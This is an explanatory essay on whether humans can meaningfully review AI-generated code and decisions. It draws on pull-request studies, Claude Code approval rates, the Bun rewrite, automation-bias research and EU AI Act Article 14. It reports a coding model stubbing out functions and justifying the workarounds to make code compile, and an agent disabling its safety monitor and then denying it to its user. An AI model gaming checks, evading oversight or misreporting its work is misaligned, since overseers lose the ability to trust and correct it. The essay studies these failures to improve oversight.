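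*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests made by AI agents in public code repositories. A person took part in reviewing only 16% of them. Much of this reflects which repositories the agents work in. In repositories that also had human-written pull requests in the sample, 29% of the agents' requests and 35% of the human-written ones had no recorded review. A person took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the human-written ones.

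The comments differed more. About 26% of people's comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failed test, compared with 2% on human-written pull requests. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 reviewers, who gave lower priority to writing feedback when the author was an AI.

Code that a person wrote with AI may get the least attention. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests of this kind had no review or comment from anyone else. Other developers may assume that the person who used the AI has already checked its work, but that person also wants the change accepted.

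Some of the gaps in review are deliberate. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), projects that sometimes skip review skipped it for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of their bug fixes. Overall, the share of agents' changes that went unreviewed fell over time. A bad test can let many later faults through, because reviewers with little time rely on tests to judge everything else. This weakens the apparent case for reading bug fixes first, which is that a faulty test doesn't break the program.

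### Errors missing from the record

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures count only faults that someone noticed.

Suppose a company accepts 1,000 code changes, of which 40 are faulty, and people later notice and undo half of the faulty ones. That makes 20 reversals, or 2% of accepted changes. A year later, it accepts 3,000 changes, of which 240 are faulty, but fewer people know the code and they notice and undo only a quarter of the faulty ones. That makes 60 reversals, which is again 2%, although the share of faulty changes has doubled from 4% to 8%.

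Similarly, a high approval rate doesn't show whether people review carefully. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before it runs certain commands. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them.

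Measuring the false acceptance rate requires knowing which requests are dangerous. In one such test, run by Anthropic and reported by the developer website Hyrax, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), a false acceptance rate of about 86%. They stopped roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%), and its performance didn't decline.

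Anthropic published the comparison to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the result. The catch rate also doesn't show how many safe commands the classifier blocks. But business users of the automatic mode completed about 25% more pull requests, which suggests that the classifier doesn't block very much.

### How much a person can read

The best-known figures on code review speed are older than AI coding tools. A summary published by the trade site CMCrossroads covers 2,500 code reviews by 50 developers at the network equipment company Cisco, completed in 2006. It advises reviewers to read at most 400–500 lines an hour, for no more than about an hour at a time, and concludes that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. The company that sold Cisco its review software did the analysis, but independent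 research supports an even slower pace. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) recommends 200 lines an hour or less. Developers who checked their own code at that pace found just over half of the defects.

At 400 lines an hour, the programmer would need five hours for her 2,000-line change, and she has ten minutes.

A much larger change was made to Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes using Claude to translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days, or about 48,700 lines a day. A reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour for eight hours reads 3,200 lines, so keeping up would have taken about 15 full-time reviewers, each reading for far longer each day than the Cisco summary advises.

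Even this understates the work, because the finished change added 1,009,272 lines. Reading them once would take one person about 315 working days. Sumner estimates that writing the new version by hand would have taken three engineers a year, or about 750 working days. Writing the code by hand would therefore have taken about 2.4 times as much work as checking it, but that difference is little help to reviewers when a machine writes the code in 11 days.

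Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun. He replaced line-by-line human review with several other checks:

- The existing test suite made over a million individual checks. Its tests were in a third language, so they worked on both versions of Bun.
- Two further copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the new code, without the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that it was wrong.
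- Sumner read much of the code beside the original, and checked whether the AI reviewers were finding real differences.

Sumner also learned to distrust explanations. When he told Claude to get the code to compile, it replaced some functions with empty stand-ins and added long comments to justify its workarounds. He instructed the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

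The new version introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked for an error also added a file to a list. Rust leaves such checks out of the released program, so the file was never added. A tired person comparing the two versions could easily have approved that line.

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), who created Zig, asks why tests that had already missed so many bugs should be good enough for a million lines of code that nobody had reviewed. This overstates the lack of review, since Sumner read a lot of the code, but the objection is fair. Tests can show that the new program behaves like the old one only in the cases they cover. The AI reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the code, so they probably shared some of its blind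 spots. But Rust's compiler rejects several kinds of memory error that Zig's accepts, and the new version fixed 128 bugs in the old one. Sumner also had a working original to compare with, which most new software doesn't have.

### When volume grows faster than review

Reviewers can keep up only if the number of items times the time each one needs is no more than the time they have. *Flow-by-Flow*, the theoretical paper on review agencies, calculates how long hiring more reviewers helps. If the work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years, because 1.3 to the power of 2.6 is about 2.

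Reviewers who run out of time can let work wait or check it less, and patent examiners seem to check it less. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research that found that when a promotion left examiners fewer hours per application, they searched less, granted more patents, and granted patents that were less likely to be valid.

After the call to double output at the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests waited about 20% longer than others between the first human review and a final decision, even among changes of similar size by the same developer. A backlog slows work, but it is safer than hurried approval because everyone knows that a waiting change hasn't been approved.

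More accurate systems reduce total harm only if the error rate falls by a larger factor than volume grows. At the review agency in the earlier example, harmful approvals rose by half because applications tripled while the error rate only halved. Whether that is acceptable depends on the value of the extra work. Three times as many useful programs might justify 50% more faults, but the lower error rate does not help a patient harmed by an additional faulty medical device.

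### The verification burden

Checking also takes time and effort that AI was supposed to save. Karen Feigh, an engineer at Georgia Tech who studies how people work with automated systems, discusses this verification burden in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an article republished by the Kansas Press Association. A writer usually knows when a draft is finished, but a checker has no obvious point at which to stop, because they don't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like. If they find one, they have to check the correction too, and if they find none, the time can feel wasted.

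Suppose a report takes an hour to write by hand. An AI draft takes five minutes to request and 20 to check, and three drafts in ten need another 30 minutes of repairs. The average is 5 + 20 + 0.3 × 30 = 34 minutes, which saves 26. If checking takes 50 minutes instead, the average is 64 minutes, four more than writing by hand. A worker who skips the check appears to save 55 minutes, but someone else may discover the errors months later.

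People can misjudge how much time checking takes. Feigh cites a randomised trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI but believed they were faster. That trial used tools from early 2025. Feigh and colleagues estimate that AI later raised developers' output about 1.5-fold at the company they studied, but they measured output by counting pull requests, which leaves out much of the time spent on review. Feigh therefore doesn't claim that checking always cancels the gain from AI.

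The supply of good checkers may also shrink. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI* discusses an economic model by Catalini, Hui and Wu, who expect AI to make work cheap to produce while human checking remains scarce. People learn to recognise bad work partly by doing junior jobs, and AI is taking over some of those jobs. The decline in good checkers is a prediction rather than a finding, and it would take years to show up in the quality of review.

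### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much, can affect professionals working in their own field. The persuasion experiments tested only students and online participants. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the 40 X-rays in the main set.

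| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions came without any argument, so a system can mislead an expert without being persuasive.

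People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. People who almost never find anything tend to stop looking sooner. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

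At these rates, a reviewer checking 1,000 code changes would miss 16 faults if 100 of the changes were faulty, and 3 if 10 were. A better system therefore still leaves fewer missed faults, even though the reviewer catches a smaller share of them. But if it also produces more than about five times as many changes, the reviewer would miss more faults in total than before. Reading code is very different from searching pictures, so the real rates could be higher or lower.

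The decline in the Claude Code test, from 17% to 5%, probably has several causes, including tiredness and a long run of safe requests. It suggests that a reviewer's catch rate is higher in a short trial than it would be over a full working day.

### When the agent's own account is false

A reviewer who can't read everything often asks the agent what it did. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent had removed a program's connection to a safety monitor while moving the program to a new system. The agent then falsely denied this to its user, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said the behaviour might be a harmless kind of excessive persistence, but that the company had no satisfying explanation.

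The reviewer faces the same problem whether the agent was deceptive or mistaken. One case doesn't show how often agents give false accounts, but it shows that an agent's answer can't replace a record the agent doesn't write. For the programmer, that means checking a list of deleted files before asking the agent whether it deleted anything important.

### What Article 14 requires

European law assumes that people can review AI outputs. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those for selecting job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article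 calls "automation bias".

Being aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. Doctors know that AI systems make mistakes, and *Flow-by-Flow* cites research in which explaining a system's advice often failed to reduce automation bias. Article 14 doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must catch or how many outputs one person may oversee. A company could therefore train its staff about automation bias, give them an override button and still send them more cases than they can read. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that counts as effective oversight.

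Article 14 sets stricter rules for systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law can make exceptions for police and border control. As with panels of judges, a second reviewer adds little if the same blurred photograph misleads both.

Organisations that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, considers courts that would give this task to the judges who use the system, and have them review each output and decide whether to follow it. Banks concludes that the task is too big for those judges alone and proposes a different way of involving judges. A judge who sees one case at a time would have trouble noticing, for instance, that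 a system overestimates the risk posed by one group of defendants by a few percentage points.

These duties are still untested in practice. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas such as hiring, credit and the courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. They generally do not cover ordinary code review.

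### Safeguard or formality

Accountability is a good reason to keep a person in charge even if an automatic check catches more errors. A rejected loan applicant can ask a bank employee to explain the decision and change it, and a court can hold the bank responsible if the employee ignored obvious evidence. People also catch many ordinary errors when they have time to read. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting a task, so they don't approve everything out of habit.

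The same users approve 97% of the individual commands. A plan is short and comes before the work, and the user knows what the result should be, while a command is one of hundreds. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a user may reject a plan over taste. But they suggest that people's attention is more useful on a few large decisions than on many small ones.

Critics say approval can also hide a lack of review. *Flow-by-Flow* cites the researcher Elish, who uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system without having real control over it. Feigh traces a similar complaint to the engineer David Woods, who pointed out in 1985 that automation can take over practical authority while a person keeps the responsibility. A bank employee with 20 seconds per case can't give a rejected loan applicant much of a review, even though the bank's records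 will show that a person made the decision.

He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may go ahead without human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. Suppose the programmer's team receives 100 changes a week, each 2,000 lines long, and has 40 hours to review them. At 400 lines an hour, it can read eight changes. It could read the eight riskiest, rely on automatic checks for the other 92 and mark those as unread. If it spread the time evenly instead, the company's records would show that a person had approved all 100, but each change would get only 24 minutes. That is 5,000 lines an hour, five times the speed at which, according to the Cisco summary, a reviewer has presumably stopped looking.
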